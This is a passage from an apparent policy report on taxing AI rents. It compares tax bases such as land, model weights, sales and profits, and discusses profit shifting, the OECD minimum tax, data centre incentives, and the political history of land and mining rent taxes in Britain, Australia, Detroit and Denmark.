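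But updating old values also requires recent sales. Bøttkjær (2026) reports in *Minister har lovet hjælp til bornholmerne i skatteklemme* that the updated values of flats had problems in 83 of the 98 municipalities, because the authorities had a good idea of price changes only in the largest cities. On the island of Bornholm, the official values of flats were set to rise as if the flats were in Copenhagen. The national audit office is now investigating the delays, according to B.T.'s *Rigsrevisionen vil undersøge omstridt system for ejendomsvurderinger* (2026).

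Many of these failures concern whole properties, so they are weak evidence about whether assessors can separate land from buildings. But they suggest that a government should start with a simple method and a low rate. A high rate would need values that owners trust and an appeals system that can keep up with the number of appeals.

### What could replace comparable sales for data and weights?

No leading developer sells the weights of its best model, so the weights have no market price. When one AI company buys another, the price also covers the staff, the customers and the chips. Licence fees are somewhat better evidence of what datasets are worth. An archive expected to earn $50 million a year for ten years would be worth about $307 million today at a 10% discount rate. But a court ruling could wipe out that value, and many valuable datasets earn no licence fees because their owners keep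 them for their own models.

Development costs are easier to document, but an expensive model can quickly lose its value, and taxing the costs would discourage investment.

A tax office could instead estimate what a model will earn before rivals catch up. The model in the earlier example earned $500 million a month above its running costs. With a four-month lead, it would be worth about $2 billion at release, $500 million after three months and nothing after four. An annual tax on values at 1 January would collect nothing from a model released on 2 January, because the model would have lost all its value before the next valuation.

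To avoid this problem, the tax office would have to track the model's income month by month. It might then as well tax that income directly, as a cash-flow tax does, without valuing any asset.

### Letting owners name the price

Under self-assessment, each owner names a price for their property, pays tax on that price, and has to sell to anyone who offers it. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed this for property taxes in Latin America in the 1960s, and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl later suggested extending it to most kinds of property.

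Suppose an owner thinks her plot is worth 200,000 and the annual tax is 5% of the value she declares. If she declares less than 200,000, she saves tax but risks having to sell the plot for less than she thinks it is worth. If she declares more, she pays more tax but might sell at a profit.

| Declared price | Tax | Chance of a sale that year | Expected gain or loss from a sale | Expected cost to the owner |
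|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 20% | −20,000 | 25,000 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 2% | +2,000 | 13,000 |

Declaring the honest price costs the owner least here because the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. With a 30% tax, she would do better to understate the price at 100,000 (an expected cost of 50,000, against 60,000 for the honest price). With a 1% tax, she would do better to overstate it at 300,000. The government therefore can't count on honest declarations if it sets the rate only to raise the money it wants. If the buyer also gets the buildings, the declared price has to include them, so the tax discourages building.

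The method works badly for model weights. If a developer declares a value of $100 million for weights worth $2 billion, a rival can buy them at the declared price, but the developer can secretly keep a copy. The two companies would then sell the same model, and competition would eliminate most of the income from it. A rival that expects this has less reason to buy, so the developer can understate the value with less risk.

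Secrecy causes a further problem, because a buyer cannot value a dataset without examining it, and examining it may reveal much of what he would be paying for. A government would also restrict who could buy patient records or a model that could help with cyberattacks. With fewer possible buyers, an owner can declare a low value with less risk of having to sell at that price.

Self-assessment works better for an asset that only one company can hold and that others can inspect, such as a radio frequency or a reserved grid connection. A developer that reserved a connection only to keep it from competitors would have to pay tax on its full value or risk losing it to a company that would use it.

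### How AI income leaves a country

The most valuable form of avoidance often begins before a product succeeds, when a developer sells the foreign rights to its future models to an affiliate in a low-tax country. The affiliate then receives the profits from those rights. Tax law requires the affiliate to pay what an unrelated company would have agreed to pay, but no comparable sales exist to show what that price is. Facebook transferred foreign rights to its platform to an Irish affiliate in 2010 and valued them at about $6 billion, while the American tax authority argued for nearly $20 billion. In 2025 a court chose a figure much closer to Facebook's.

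After the transfer, other affiliates pay royalties to use the rights. Suppose a British subsidiary has AI sales of £1 billion and local costs of £300 million. Without a royalty, it makes a profit of £700 million and owes £175 million in tax at Britain's 25% rate. If it pays a royalty of £650 million to the Irish affiliate, its profit falls to £50 million and its tax to £12.5 million.

A cash-flow tax has the same weakness if companies can deduct the royalty. A destination-based cash-flow tax avoids this by taxing sales to domestic customers and letting companies deduct only domestic costs. The British subsidiary would owe tax on £700 million, whatever royalty it paid. Republican leaders in the US House proposed such a tax in 2016 but dropped it after retailers objected that they would no longer be able to deduct the cost of imported goods.

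A company can also run its models abroad. It could answer a question from London in a Norwegian data centre, and the customer would probably not notice. This would avoid a British tax on compute but not one on sales.

Companies could also exploit a tax's thresholds and definitions. A group with $600 million of AI sales could split into four companies with $150 million each to stay under the $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill, unless the law counted companies with the same owner as one. A company that sells office software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for $10 could sell them together for $30 and call the assistant a free feature. Robot taxes raise a similar problem of definition. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum asks in Bloomberg Tax, "What counts as one robot?" A tax on all profits above a normal return gives companies no reason to relabel AI sales, because it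 does not depend on a definition of AI.

The table ranks four tax bases from hardest to easiest to move.

| Tax base | How it could escape the tax | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The land cannot leave | Not applicable |
| Sales to residents | Customers stay, but sellers can relabel or fail to report sales | One billing cycle |
| Data centres | Owners can ship chips abroad and build the next centre elsewhere | Months for chips, years for a new centre |
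| Model weights and the income from them | The owner can copy the file or sign the rights over to an affiliate | Hours for a copy, longer for the legal work |

### What a country that imports AI can tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests several of these bases in a model of a country like Britain, where foreign companies own the AI. These companies earn a rent of about 13% of national output and take it abroad as a licence fee, which their local customers and affiliates deduct from taxable profit. The data centres can be in either country, but the income from intellectual property always belongs to the foreign owner. The withholding tax in the table below takes a share of the licence fee before it leaves the country.

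| Policy | Long-run revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company tax only | 0.0% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee | 4.0% |

When the share of compute at home falls from 100% to 20%, revenue from the levy stays at 3.7%. A government that subsidises data centres can therefore attract the computers while the profit goes elsewhere.

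However, much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, competition eliminates the long-run profit on data centres, so the government loses nothing when they move. The main version also fixes the foreign owners' markup, so they cannot pass the levy on to customers, though companies in a competitive market probably would. The 30% withholding rate is well above what most tax treaties allow. In a version where owners supply less AI when taxes reduce their rent, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, although revenue still rises with the tax rate.

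The United States can tax the owners of the largest AI companies directly because those companies are based there. But a tax on only American providers would give foreign ones an advantage.

### The global minimum tax

Since 2024, dozens of countries have adopted a minimum tax negotiated through the OECD. Corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If an affiliate pays only 5% in some country, that country can collect the missing 10%. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, or, failing that, other countries where the group operates.

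The minimum tax reduces the reward for moving profit but is too low to protect a high rent tax. If Britain taxed rent at 50%, a company would still save 35 pence on every pound of profit it moved to a country that charged 15%. Britain might also get none of the minimum tax, because if the profit went to Ireland, Ireland would have the first claim.

The rules also leave room for countries to compete for data centres. Companies can exclude some profit from the minimum tax, based on their local payroll and physical assets. In 2026 they can exclude profit equal to 7.4% of the value of those assets, so a company with $10 billion of chips and buildings in a country could earn $740 million there without owing any minimum tax. This percentage will gradually fall to 5%.

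American groups have a broader exemption. The United States had threatened to tax investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, and in January 2026 the countries in the OECD agreement exempted groups with American parents from the two backup rules. Their Irish affiliates still owe Ireland's own 15% minimum tax. But if an American AI company moves profit to a country without a minimum tax, only the United States can collect the missing tax.

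The United States has a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, at roughly 12.6% to 14% from 2026. But it averages taxes across countries, so a company can offset profit in a tax haven against profit that another country has taxed heavily.

### Paying data centres to come

Governments also give away much of the tax base. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. This total covers their whole businesses, and some of it is tax they will pay later.

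More than 30 American states offer tax breaks specifically for data centres, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, more than the $1.3 billion that Loudoun County now expects to collect from data centres. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's cost in 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion.

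Virginia gives up about $3,480 in sales tax, at northern Virginia's 6% rate, on a chip that costs $58,000 with its share of a server. That is nearly as much as the roughly $3,610 Loudoun County collects in equipment tax on the same chip over five years.

Exempting data centre equipment from sales tax is defensible in itself, because taxing what businesses buy distorts how they produce. But most states still tax many business purchases, so the exemption favours data centres over other investment. Property tax relief on land is harder to defend. Where a site is valuable because of its cables or grid connection, the relief gives up rent that the government could have collected without driving the data centre away.

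Whether tax breaks are worth the cost depends on how many data centres would have come without them. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's data centre tax exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The economist Timothy Bartik concluded that business incentives in general change only 2% to 25% of location decisions. Suppose a state gives $50 million to each of ten data centres. If 90% came because of the money, the state paid about $56 million for each one it attracted. At 25%, the top of Bartik's range, it paid $200 million.

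Data centres probably respond to tax more than most businesses, since they can serve customers from far away. But the auditors made their estimate before grid connections became so scarce. A developer who cannot get power in the next state for several years has little choice about where to build, so a state with spare capacity can now charge for connections it once had to offer alongside a tax break.

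## Getting an AI rent tax passed and keeping it

Economists tend to like land value taxes, but governments rarely pass them. In November 2023 a University of Chicago research centre asked 41 prominent economists whether Detroit's plan to shift property tax from buildings to land would substantially help the city grow over ten years. Twenty-two agreed and one disagreed, according to *Detroit Land Value Tax Proposal (2023–24)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia run by followers of Henry George. The plan had stalled in Michigan's legislature three weeks earlier.

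A land tax that replaces worse taxes leaves most people a little better off, but they may never connect the gain to the tax. The owners who lose know exactly how much they have lost, many of them on the day the tax is announced.

### Britain's land duties

David Lloyd George, the Liberal finance minister, put four land duties into his 1909 budget. The encyclopedia entry *David Lloyd George* lists a 20% duty on the rise in a site's value when the owner sold or transferred it, a yearly duty of about 0.2% on undeveloped land, and a duty on mineral rights. The fourth duty applied when a long lease ended. The House of Lords, full of large landowners, blocked the budget for a year, and it became law only after a general election.

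The duties required a valuation of nearly every plot in the country. Lloyd George warned parliament that this meant "a complete reconstruction of the method of valuing property" (Hansard, 1909). Existing taxes did not separate land from buildings, and no official records listed who held which interest in a site.

Lloyd George expected the duties to raise only £600,000 in the first year, out of total tax revenue of £142 million (Hansard, 1910). By March 1913, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1913), the valuation had cost £1,356,000 and the duties had raised £223,430. Lloyd George referred the MP to an earlier answer for the correct figures and could not say when the revenue would catch up with the cost. The comparison was a little unfair, since much of the money went on a first valuation that later taxes could have used, but it did the duties great harm.

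The magazine Works in Progress adds that bad drafting turned the increment duty into a tax on builders' profits and caused a crash in construction. The drafting did have that effect on the tax, but it is doubtful that it caused the crash, because British house building had been falling for several years before 1909. Parliament repealed three of the four duties in 1920 and kept the one on minerals, as *The 1909 People's Budget (United Kingdom)* records. By then Lloyd George was prime minister in a coalition that depended on Conservative votes.

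Henry George's followers had proposed valuing every site first and then taxing all of them at a low rate that would rise gradually, according to *The Lloyd George Land Taxes* (2011). Lloyd George instead mainly taxed transfers and empty land, so an owner could put off the largest duty by not selling. The British failure is therefore better evidence about valuation and drafting than about a general land value tax.

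### Australia's mining tax

In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a 40% tax on mining profits above the interest rate on government bonds. The government would also cover 40% of losses, which made the plan close to a cash-flow tax. Mining companies gave little weight to a refund that might arrive many years later, from a government they didn't trust. They spent about A$22 million campaigning against the tax, which the government expected to raise A$12 billion in its first two years. Rudd had other troubles, but the campaign helped persuade his party to replace him in June.

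His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a new version with the three largest companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. It covered only coal and iron ore, had an effective rate of 22.5%, and started from a higher threshold. Companies could also deduct the May 2010 market value of their existing mines over up to 25 years. The owner of a mine that had cost 4 billion to build and was worth 10 billion could deduct the full 10 billion. This protected shareholders who had bought at a high price, but it exempted all the rent investors already expected.

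Australia's Minerals Resource Rent Tax raised A$126 million in its first six months, against a forecast of A$2 billion for the year. Falling ore prices were partly to blame, as was a credit for the royalties that companies paid to state governments. Several states raised their royalties, and the credit shifted the cost to the national government. The tax had paid for very little, so it had few defenders by the time Parliament repealed it in 2014.

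### Detroit's plan

Detroit had the highest property tax of any major American city, and Mayor Mike Duggan wanted to shift part of it from buildings to land. His plan, described in the City of Detroit's *Proposition to let Detroiters vote on Land Value Tax plan* (2023), would have cut the tax on buildings by 14 mills and raised the tax on land from 85 mills to 189. A mill is $1 per $1,000 of taxable value, which in Michigan is at most half of market value. The city estimated that 97% of homeowners would pay less, with an average cut of 17%, or about $184 a year.

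Duggan presented the plan as a way to make land speculators pay. But land in Detroit was so cheap that the yearly tax on an average vacant lot would have risen only from $30 to $67. Across the roughly 30,000 neglected private lots he complained about, the increase comes to about $1.1 million a year. An analyst told BridgeDetroit (2023) that an owner waiting for a big developer would still have reason to wait. Much of the money would have had to come from more valuable sites. The Tax Policy Center's *Detroit Considers Shift From Property To Land Value Taxation* notes that scrapyard owners' bills could also have more than doubled.

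The city tried to win over opponents with concessions to one group at a time. It spared urban farms and community gardens, guaranteed that people with up to four side lots would pay no more overall, and in an earlier version offered credits to cap the increase for some existing businesses. The plan needed approval from the state legislature, the city council and the voters, but it never got through the legislature. On 11 October 2023 the vote in the state House deadlocked at 50 to 50, with ten Democrats against and eight not voting, and the Speaker shelved the bills.

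Opponents had different reasons. Some residents did not trust the assessor's office, because the city had overtaxed homeowners by $600 million in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. One Democrat objected to "a huge tax break for billionaire property developers", since owners of the best-used downtown buildings stood to save 10% to 12%, and a conservative group called the plan corporate welfare. A legislator from Ann Arbor voted no partly because the bill excluded her city. Four of the nine members of Detroit's council lobbied against the bill, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Duggan later blamed Republicans who turned against the Speaker's priority and Democrats who withheld their votes to trade for other bills.

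The bills expired at the end of 2024. Duggan's successor, Mary Sheffield, has proposed cutting property taxes by 30% to 60% and making up the revenue from sources such as a tax on sports and concert tickets, according to The Conversation's *Detroit's high property taxes are driving a housing affordability crisis*. The land tax still has advocates, including a former city finance official whom Staes (2026) interviewed in *How to Make Detroit More Affordable (w/ Steve Watson)*. He would combine it with a ticket fee and a larger share of online gambling revenue.

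### Why Denmark's tax lasted

Denmark has taxed land for a century. Smallholders pressed for the tax early on through their own organisations, a base of support that Detroit's campaign lacked. They farmed a few acres intensively, so they expected to pay less under a land tax than the owners of large estates would. The revenue goes to municipalities, which would have to replace it if parliament abolished the tax.

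Danish governments have also eased the tax whenever it started to hurt. They capped annual increases and kept using old valuations for years. When new valuations took effect in 2024, people who already owned their homes got a discount that cancelled any immediate rise in their total property tax and lasts until they sell. They can also defer later increases as a loan against the house. The discount makes moving more expensive, which a pure land tax would not do.

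None of this shows that Danes want a heavy land tax. The Justice Party, which followed Henry George's ideas, entered a coalition government in 1957 and lost all its seats in parliament in 1960.

### Would owners of AI put up the same fight?

The losers from rent taxes are few and rich. If Australia's first tax had raised what the government expected, it would have been worth about A$270 a year to each Australian, while each of the largest mining companies stood to save billions by defeating it. Shares in AI companies belong to an even narrower group than land does. About two thirds of American households own their home, whereas the richest tenth hold roughly nine tenths of household-owned shares. Fewer voters would lose much from an AI rent tax than from a land value tax, but those who did would have more money to fight it.

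They would also have sympathetic allies, because most American households own a few shares, usually through a retirement account. If a rent tax reduced the value of the big technology companies by 10%, the saver in the earlier example, who has about $20,000 in those companies, would lose about $2,000. That is much less than a homeowner could lose from a large land tax, but opponents of the rent tax would surely talk more about the saver than about the founders.

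AI companies can threaten to leave, which no landowner can do. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warning that if the government taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Australian mining companies could not move their ore, but their threat to dig elsewhere still worked. For AI, the more credible threat is that new companies will start abroad. An established American company would find it hard to escape the tax by moving its headquarters, because US tax law still treats it as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

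Homeowners with valuable land and small incomes are a serious obstacle to land taxes. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer with a high valuation and no profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. xAI would owe nothing that year under a tax on profit above the normal return, while an annual tax on the value of its shares or chips would require cash it did not have. The objection that some owners cannot pay is therefore a reason to choose the right tax base, and has little force against a rent tax.

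The complaint of people who bought at full price also applies to AI, and it became stronger in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Before then, most of the loss from a new tax would have fallen on founders, employees and early investors, many of whom had paid very little for their shares, but now some of it would fall on people who bought last month.

A profit tax needs no official value for a model or a dataset, so it would avoid valuation disputes like one German landowner's over the depth of a garden. AI companies would instead dispute royalties and transfers between affiliates. Those disputes are slow and expensive, but they involve a few dozen companies with good lawyers. A mistake would not affect thousands of households that remember the last one, as it could in Detroit.

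### Acting before the rent is in the share price

The best time to announce a rent tax is before investors expect much rent. Suppose an AI developer has a one-in-ten chance of earning rent worth $1 trillion. If we ignore interest and risk aversion, that chance is worth $100 billion to its shareholders.

| When the government announces a 50% rent tax | Value of the expected rent | Shareholders' loss that day |
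|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows whether the developer will succeed | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| After it has succeeded | $1 trillion | $500 billion |

If the developer succeeds, the government collects the same amount whether it acts early or late. Acting early costs shareholders a tenth as much on the day the tax passes, and they have less money to spend on resisting it. People who invest afterwards know about the tax and pay less for their shares.

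An early tax can seem unnecessary, because in nine cases out of ten the rent never appears. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Fulton that strong profits at AI companies "could be another signal for policymakers to get involved". Strong profits are a sensible test of whether rent exists, but a bad guide to when to introduce the tax, because share prices rise well before the profits arrive.

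A government can avoid guessing whether rent will appear by passing a tax early that collects money only if it does. A cash-flow tax does this, but refunding losses would make it expensive in a construction boom, when companies invest far more than they earn. The government could instead let companies carry their losses forward with interest, which costs nothing at the start, although a developer that fails would get no relief. The government would then have to resist raising the rate once a winner emerged.

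### How popular are AI taxes?

American polls in 2026 found majorities for taxing AI companies, though the figures depend on the question. The research firm Verasight ran two surveys of its own. One, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), asked about a law to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), let people choose any number of policies from a list of seven.

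*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) used a harder test, showing people short arguments for and against each idea before asking for their verdict. Blue Rose Research ran the polling for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI. Ramzanali cites two more polls, from the campaign groups Project 270 and Working Families Power.

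| Sponsor and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 1,690 adults, late June | A transfer of 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% in favour, or 64% when the question named Sanders |
| Verasight, 1,000 adults, early June | Seven policies, choosing any number | 39.9% chose taxing AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend, 37.3% free retraining, 8.7% doing nothing |
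| Working Families Power, working-class voters, June | A tax on "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to support workers | 69% in favour |
| CSAIP, 56,000 people, published in August | 79 economic policies, after arguments on both sides | 61 had more supporters than opponents |
| Project 270, voters in battleground states, October | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% in favour |

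When the question left out Sanders's name, 59% of Republicans supported the stock transfer, compared with 48% when it included his name. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* prints the version with his name. That version does not mention any cost to pension savers or risk to investment, both of which a campaign against the bill would raise.

CSAIP's results are more useful to a government choosing how to spend the money. Job training and other help for workers did significantly better than taxes or public ownership, so a rent tax might be easier to pass if it funds that help. CSAIP wants action on AI and is not a neutral sponsor. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes new technology taxes, attacked an earlier Blue Rose report as Democratic Party messaging, citing a final slide on which rhetoric "increases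 support for Democrats". That is a good reason to distrust a poll's wording, but Verasight's neutral question produced a similar majority.

Even a popular tax may not pass. Nearly every homeowner in Detroit stood to gain, and the bill still failed. These polls measure how many people like a tax, but they give little evidence of how many would change their vote over it.

### What the industry wants

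AI companies and their investors have put a lot of money into American politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. The two groups have fought mostly over regulation and whether federal law should override state law, rather than over tax. But the money would be available for a fight over tax, and it is several times what the Australian miners spent. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found broad public scepticism about AI, so accepting the money may also hurt candidates.

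The leading developers do not oppose higher taxes in principle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that extreme inequality would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds", as Fulton reports. He told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In 2025 he had suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government, which would tax sales rather than rent.

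OpenAI's support for higher taxes on capital and for a public fund doesn't settle how much OpenAI itself would pay. The stakes in its fund would also come from "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying A.I.", according to Coy's *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I.* That would spread the fund's risk, but it would also mean other firms share the cost. Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared now looked less likely, which weakens one argument for acting soon.

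These statements are somewhat useful, because a company that has publicly asked for a tax will find it awkward to campaign against one. But companies risk little by making them until a bill sets a rate. Australian mining companies also said they could accept a profit-based tax in principle.

The Tax Foundation has made the fullest case against special AI taxes. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that governments should not design tax policy around extreme scenarios, and that a tax meant to slow AI would be as foolish as a nineteenth-century tax on railways. He would prefer a value added tax, easier hiring and better deductions for training. He also says that corporate income tax already covers AI profits, and that lawmakers could focus it on "supernormal" profits by allowing full deductions for capital and labour.

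This is a strong objection to taxing tokens or chips, but it hardly applies to taxing rent. A corporate tax confined to supernormal profits is a rent tax, so only the rate remains in dispute.

Politicians do not divide neatly by party either. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Fulton that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The federal government would struggle to tax land. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a land tax is the clearest example. Suppose two states have equal populations and each has to pay $10 billion. If one has land worth $2 trillion and the other $500 billion, the first would need a rate of 0.5% and the second a rate of 2%. States and cities don't face this rule, so they are the natural place for an American land tax.

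Profits are easier to tax. The Sixteenth Amendment (1913) freed income taxes from the population rule, and in 1911 the Supreme Court had already upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, so a cash-flow tax would probably survive. An annual federal tax on the value of shares or chips would be much riskier. In *Moore v. United States* (2024) the court upheld a tax on shareholders in foreign companies for profits the companies had not yet paid out, but it deliberately left open whether Congress can tax wealth or unrealised gains. Congress would certainly have trouble with the half of Altman's 2021 plan that taxes land value at 2.5% a year.

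A compulsory transfer of shares, as in the Sanders bill, may also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Courts hardly ever apply this rule to taxes, however heavy. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year, without paying for it. The raisin programme was a market regulation, not a tax, and a company that issues new shares does not hand over existing ones. Still, a demand for half the equity and seats on the board is closer to the raisin requirement than an ordinary tax is. A tax that companies could choose to pay in either cash or shares would be legally safer.

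A state token tax would invite the same legal challenges as Maryland's tax on digital advertising. Maryland passed that tax in 2021, charging large companies 2.5% to 10% of their revenue from digital advertising in the state. A county judge struck it down in 2022, partly because a federal law forbids states to single out electronic commerce for special taxes. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the companies had not first gone through the state's tax appeals process. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Maryland could not stop companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. Challenges to a token tax would be particularly likely if a customer paid it on advice from a chatbot but not on advice from an accountant. A general sales tax on services would avoid most of these challenges.

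### Tariff threats from the United States

Countries that tax the rents of imported AI risk retaliation. In December 2019 American officials threatened tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, because of France's digital services tax. France kept the tax, and those tariffs never took effect.

Canada dropped its own 3% tax on 29 June 2025, the day before the first payments were due and two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada's budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, so a tariff that cost exporters only 1% of their sales would have cost them more than C$5 billion a year, over three times the tax's expected revenue.

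Britain kept its 2% digital services tax under a 2025 trade agreement with the United States, so retaliation is not automatic. The main American complaint is that high revenue thresholds catch mostly American companies. A value added tax on AI services, or a rent tax on every industry, would be easier to defend because it would treat British and American companies alike. A country that imports AI services and depends heavily on the American market should probably not begin with a special tax on AI revenue.

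### Designs that help a tax survive

A gradual start reduces the loss to current owners. In the earlier example, a 5% land tax that starts at once halves the price of a 200,000 site. If the tax starts ten years after the announcement, the price falls only to about 139,000. But the delay also gives opponents ten years to repeal a tax that has not yet funded anything, so it is better to start with a low rate and raise it on a fixed schedule. A phased-in rate suits lasting rents, such as those from well-located sites, but would be useless for the scarcity margin on chips, which could disappear before the rate reached its full level.

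Owners who are short of cash can be allowed to defer the tax. A pensioner who postpones a land tax of 3,000 a year for ten years, at 3% interest, would owe about 34,000, which is 7% of the value of a 500,000 home. Her heirs or the buyer can pay the debt when the home is sold. An AI start-up could similarly postpone a tax on its assets, with interest, until it made a profit or sold shares to the public. The government should take a claim on the company in return, because some start-ups will fail before they pay.

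Visible payments can create a group of voters who will defend the source of the money. When Alaska's governor halved the state's annual dividend in 2016, the reaction was furious, and his successor won in 2018 on a promise of larger payments. But a dividend does not guarantee that a tax will survive. Canada returned most of the revenue from its consumer carbon tax to households but still scrapped the tax in 2025. Drivers saw the price of petrol every week, while many people did not know they were receiving a rebate or underestimated its size. A tax on AI companies' rent has an advantage because it should add little to anyone's bills, but the payment should still have a name that people connect with the tax.

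A local share of the revenue gives mayors and county boards a reason to defend the tax. Loudoun County shows how attached a local government can become to money from data centres. The newspaper article *Land Tax Finance* reported at the time that Lloyd George had promised local authorities half of the £600,000 he expected from his duties, but the duties raised very little, so the promised share won him little support. Australia's royalty credit failed because it let the states raise their royalties at the national government's expense. A national government that taxes AI rent could avoid both mistakes by giving the places that host data centres a fixed percentage of what it actually collects, with no credit for new local taxes.
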